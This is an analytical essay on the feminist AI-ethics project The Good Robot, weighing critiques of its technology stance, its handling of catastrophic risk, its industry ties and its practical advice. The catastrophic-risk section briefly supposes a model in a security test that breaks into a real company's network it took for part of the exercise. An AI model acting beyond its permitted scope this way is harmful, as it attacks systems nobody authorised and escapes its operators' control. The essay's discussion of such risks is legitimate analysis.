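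One guest in those episodes came from the AI Now Institute, where McInerney has a research fellowship, according to the institute's profile *Kerry McInerney*. The fellowship puts her close to people who try to influence AI policy, but it is a research position. The profile describes her scholarship on race, gender and technology at some length and mentions the podcast in half a sentence.

Neither institution reports that a law, a regulator's guidance or a parliamentary report has cited the show. Such a citation would be the clearest sign of influence on policy, and the transcripts make the show easy to cite. But officials usually cite a research paper in preference to an interview, even if they first heard the idea in the interview, so an episode could affect policy in ways nobody could trace.

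According to The Good Robot, Drage has also presented findings to the United Nations, the bank NatWest and the Open Data Institute. Its account does not link these talks to any episode or describe what the audiences did afterwards.

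## Objections to its critical stance, and the replies

Few critics seem to have taken on The Good Robot by name in print. The two hostile listener reviews give no reasons. The most serious complaint comes from a reviewer, summarised by AInauten, who found no meaningful answers in Drage's book *What If We Got AI Right?* Most of the objections below therefore come from people writing about other subjects: Jerusalem Demsas on women's attitudes to technology, Garrison Lovely on the AI industry, and Sarah Sharma on Silicon Valley's version of feminism. They criticise views that Drage and McInerney hold or appear to hold, so their arguments may count against the project, but they are not evidence of how people received it.

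### Hostility to technology

Demsas (2025), in *Why women should be techno-optimists*, starts from a poll by the American magazine *The Argument*, which asked people whether their city or town should allow self-driving cars. It found that 19% of women would allow them and 48% would ban them, compared with 39% and 32% of men. About a third of women and slightly fewer men were unsure, so the gap mostly reflects opposition rather than indecision. Demsas found a similar gap in a Gallup poll from March 2025, in which 41% of men and 16% of women strongly favoured nuclear energy.

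Some commentators treat such numbers as a fact about women. The investor Peter Thiel has speculated that technology stagnated because America became a "feminized, risk-averse society". Demsas calls this thinking lazy, because women have arguably gained more from new technology than anyone else. The economist Claudia Goldin has argued that the contraceptive pill let women control when they had children and so plan a career. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and piped water saved women hours each day. Demsas thinks self-driving cars could also save mothers time, since they do most of the driving to basketball practice.

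Applied to Drage and McInerney, the argument is that a podcaster can interview people whom an existing technology has harmed, but not the woman who would have had five more free hours a week if her town had not banned something. Researchers who start from harm will therefore tend to underestimate the harm caused by delay, and if Demsas is right about the history, much of that harm falls on women.

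The hosts can point to their constructive aims. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies says the idea of the good robot is meant partly to help guests imagine other ways of making technology. Bloomsbury Academic advertises the 2024 collection as a study of technology's "radical possibilities" for disrupting patriarchy, colonialism and racism. The book's subjects include Buddhist approaches to making AI compassionate and Indigenous perspectives on how people and AI might relate, according to The Good Robot. These descriptions, which come from the project and its publisher, show that the hosts do not oppose technology as such, but they do not show that the hosts weigh its benefits well.

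Demsas's best example, the pill, also supports the hosts' approach. In Goldin's account, the pill mattered because it gave women power over their own decisions, which is a judgement about who gains. Someone who had asked the hosts' questions when the pill was new would have had good reason to support it, and also to ask about side effects and who could get a prescription. The poll also doesn't link women's caution to feminist scholarship, and a woman who has never heard of Drage may be cautious because she doubts that the car will stop.

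The remaining objection is narrower. The hosts ask who gains from a technology and whom it harms, but their questions do not require them to ask who loses if nobody builds it. Their discussion of complicity, which included a blood glucose monitor as an example, has this gap. A person with diabetes can accept that the monitor is complicit in something and still need to weigh that against staying alive, which plainly matters more. The hosts could add the missing question without giving up any of the others.

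### Catastrophic risk

The hosts of The Good Robot discuss existential risk at most length in the episode *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. The guests are humanities scholars who had written *Calamity Theory* (2021), a critique of the study of existential risk. Schuster and Woods mainly criticize the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they associate with transhumanism, the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present bodies and minds. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

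Schuster objects that this definition values intelligence and does not mention humans, animals or ecosystems. A catastrophe could kill many people and still fall outside it, provided the survivors could fulfil the potential. But according to Schuster, Bostrom counts it as an existential failure if people never become transhuman, however well they live. Woods finds it odd that Bostrom ranks superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one, as the worst danger on his list while also hoping that humanity will become superintelligent.

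McInerney applied the point about value to history, saying that most of the field's leading thinkers had not seriously grappled with race and colonialism and still did not understand famines in the British Empire as existential risks to the groups that suffered them. She also asked who gets to be "at risk", saying that in talk about AI, China often appears as the outside threat and white men in Silicon Valley as the people in danger. (She co-leads a Cambridge project on AI and international relations, according to Machine Ethics' *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney*.) Woods said that writers in Bostrom's tradition describe past genocides as something like blips on the way to higher intelligence, and called such language offensive. Drage also found the nonchalance difficult to read, and remarked at the end that the "slow violence of capitalism" is less sexy than a sudden existential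 crisis.

Schuster's remedy concerns how people make decisions. He described a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk suggested studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Schuster said that most of those volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that he heard nothing in the lecture about asking them. He thinks consent, consultation and cooperation themselves make the world less risky.

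These are good arguments about what to value and who should decide, but they leave open whether AI could kill everyone, and neither host said how likely that is. Someone who rejects Bostrom's ethics entirely still has reason to care about the answer. Woods conceded that the field had changed quickly and that many people in it now do ordinary risk analysis for policymakers, without Bostrom's extreme model. He also stressed that technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn had put millions of dollars into the field. That funding is a reason to read its work carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. The episode ends by thanking the podcast's own donor and foundation, and the hosts would rightly reject a critic who dismissed the podcast on those grounds alone.

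Drage returned to the subject in May 2025, in the Good Robot episode *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas*. The episode notes describe transhumanists as obsessed with two extremes, radical abundance and total extinction. In her 2026 book, subtitled *How to stop catastrophising and build an ethical future*, she makes the political claim that this fixation hinders reform. Drage wants people to tackle problems such as biased police algorithms and "state capture", the hold that large technology companies gain over governments. She traces the AI arms race to a culture in which billionaires try to cheat death. She proposes starting with a new language for deciding what AI is for and how people should use it.

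The book's case against catastrophising combines the claim that the prophecies are unfounded with the claim that they crowd out reform. In her endorsement, Hayles credits Drage with dismantling the prophecies. Either claim could be true without the other, since a danger can be real and still take up too much of the debate.

The science writer Philip Ball shares Drage's view on the first claim, calling AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). But events in September 2026 make that explanation harder to accept. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction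 within the next decade above 10%. A company may profit from making its product sound powerful, but it is less clear what Coxon gained by quitting and calling two employers irresponsible. Franzen is unpersuaded by the warnings and worries more about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others, a fear much closer to the hosts' own.

Personal estimates like Hubinger's are weak evidence, and Woods called the field's extinction event "deeply imaginary". But people can lose control of an AI system without going extinct. Suppose a model in a security test broke into a real company's network because it mistook the network for part of the exercise. That would come nowhere near ending humanity, but the model would have attacked a system that nobody meant it to attack. A critic who dismissed every warning about control along with the predictions of extinction would have nothing to say about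 such a case.

Lovely's book *Obsolete* bears on Drage's second claim, about crowding out. According to Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely divides the debate into worriers, who expect catastrophe, accelerationists, who want to build as fast as possible, and critics, who doubt that human-level AI is even possible. Critics and accelerationists can agree that hypothetical threats should not determine policy now. This agreement is awkward for a feminist reformer because the accelerationists include the investor Marc Andreessen. Lovely calls himself a "reformer" and attributes both present harms and possible catastrophes to the same causes, "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". His examples range from chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves to AI systems that threaten security.

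If Lovely is right, reformers need not choose between the two. A law making companies liable for the damage their models cause would help both a bereaved family and the owner of a hacked network. Other measures overlap less. An audit of a police algorithm would not stop a hack, and legislators have limited time. Drage's claim may therefore hold in particular cases, but it needs examples, such as a bill on police algorithms that a parliament dropped in order to debate extinction.

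The project has not excluded people who work on catastrophic risk. The 2024 collection includes "Good Technology Is Intergenerational" by Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode Justice, backed a California bill that year to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. The essay may not be about extinction, but anyone who thinks technology must be good for future generations has a reason to care about preventing it.

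The hosts could take catastrophic risk seriously without adopting Bostrom's values, because their own episode already contains an argument for doing so. Schuster complained that nobody had asked the islanders about the volcanoes. Coxon similarly charges that two companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Who builds a technology, who gains from it and who bears the danger are good questions to ask about a system that might escape control. The objection that Drage and McInerney dismiss catastrophic risk is therefore partly right. They have good reasons to distrust how some people talk about the risk, but they have too readily treated those reasons as grounds for setting it aside.

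### Closeness to industry

Demsas wants feminists to be friendlier to technology, but Sharma (2026), in *Insufferable Tools*, thinks some of them are already far too friendly. Sharma, a media theorist at the University of Toronto, criticises what she calls "Big Tech Feminism", a kind of inclusion that brings women, people of colour and queer people into the industry's existing order and makes them useful there. One chapter is titled "The Woman in Tech: A Useful Device". The leaders of the big companies like to describe technology as a set of neutral tools, but Sharma argues that they have built environments, first online and increasingly offline, in which the users are the tools.

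On this view, a company that hires more women engineers gains better tools and keeps all its power. Feminist advisers could similarly help the company by removing a product's most embarrassing faults, leaving it free to sell the product.

A critic would have some grounds to argue that The Good Robot is too close to the AI industry. The collection's contributors include Agüera y Arcas of Google and Mitchell of Hugging Face, and Drage advises companies on the AI Act through the Ammagamma project. The podcast also aims to give AI companies practical tools, which presupposes that there will be a product.

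But an author's employer is weak evidence of what an essay argues, and the collection gives plenty of room to the industry's critics. Bloomsbury Academic promises "critical voices in the tech industry". D'Ignazio, Chandler and Halberstam, who wrote for the final part, on rebellions, are not seeking a place inside companies like Google. Other contributors recommend leaving social media, which is against the interests of the companies that run it. The hosts' hiring study contradicted a central sales claim of the vendors it examined. The project's known funders are an individual donor and a foundation, neither of them an AI company.

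The two circles also overlap. Alex Hanna, a former guest on the podcast, praises Sharma's book on its publisher's page. Mitchell, a contributor whom Sharma's readers might suspect because of her years in the industry, shares their suspicion. She commends Drage's book for its analysis of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical talk to improve a company's image without changing its conduct.

Sharma's objection applies more strongly to the hosts' advisory work than to their books. It fits an adviser who can only improve a product, but not one who can persuade a company to abandon it. Neither the hosts nor the companies seem to have published a case in which the hosts' advice led a company to abandon a product. The AI Act work is especially hard to judge from outside, because a company that wants to comply with a law may end up with a safer system or only better paperwork.

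### Usable advice

According to the project's website, the collection's essays lay out a path towards a better technological future. Such a path should help someone who has to make a choice. Suppose a designer is working on software that scores job applicants' personalities from video interviews, the kind of product that Drage and McInerney studied in 2022. If she consults two of the essays and takes their titles at face value, she will find Mitchell describing good technology as inclusive and Halberstam describing it as a fantasy.

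Mitchell's answer gives the designer many things to do, and anyone can check whether she has done them. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the software passes 60 men (30%) and 36 women (18%), the designer looks for the cause. She may find that the software learned from past employees who were mostly men. She then adjusts it until 48 men and 48 women pass. She can also test it on people who stammer or whose faces are partly paralysed, and let applicants answer in writing.

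But the Cambridge students' demonstration program gave the same person different personality scores when the lighting or background changed. If the designer's software has that fault too, her corrected version will treat men and women equally but still be worthless, because it will reject 152 of each for reasons that have nothing to do with the job. A designer who asks only whether the tool is inclusive could release it without seeing a problem.

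Halberstam's answer would make the designer doubt the whole enterprise, and for the personality score that doubt is justified. But if good technology is a fantasy, then captioning software that lets a deaf applicant follow an interview cannot be good either, and the designer has no reason to build it while refusing to build the score. The employer also still has 400 applicants to assess. If managers go back to choosing whoever they enjoyed talking to, their prejudices may do as much damage as the software did, and Halberstam's answer gives no way to compare the two harms.

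The two answers work better together, if the designer takes them in the right order. She should first ask whether a face on a video can reveal personality at all and then, only if it can, whom the software leaves out. She would learn that order from the hosts' hiring study, however, not from either essay's answer. She has to decide about the captioning software herself, because Mitchell's answer gives her a reason to improve it and Halberstam's gives her a reason to doubt that improvement can make it good.

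The editors could fairly reply that they published a book of ideas, not a manual. A checklist can also mislead, as the equal pass rates did. Some of their contributors are also quite specific. Goswami's call for an emergency exit, for example, could easily become an applicant's right to refuse the video interview and see a person instead, without penalty. So feminist thinking is specific enough for designers to use. The collection's weakness is that it doesn't prioritize among its answers. A few pages on which question to ask first, and what to do when two good answers conflict, would do much to fix this.
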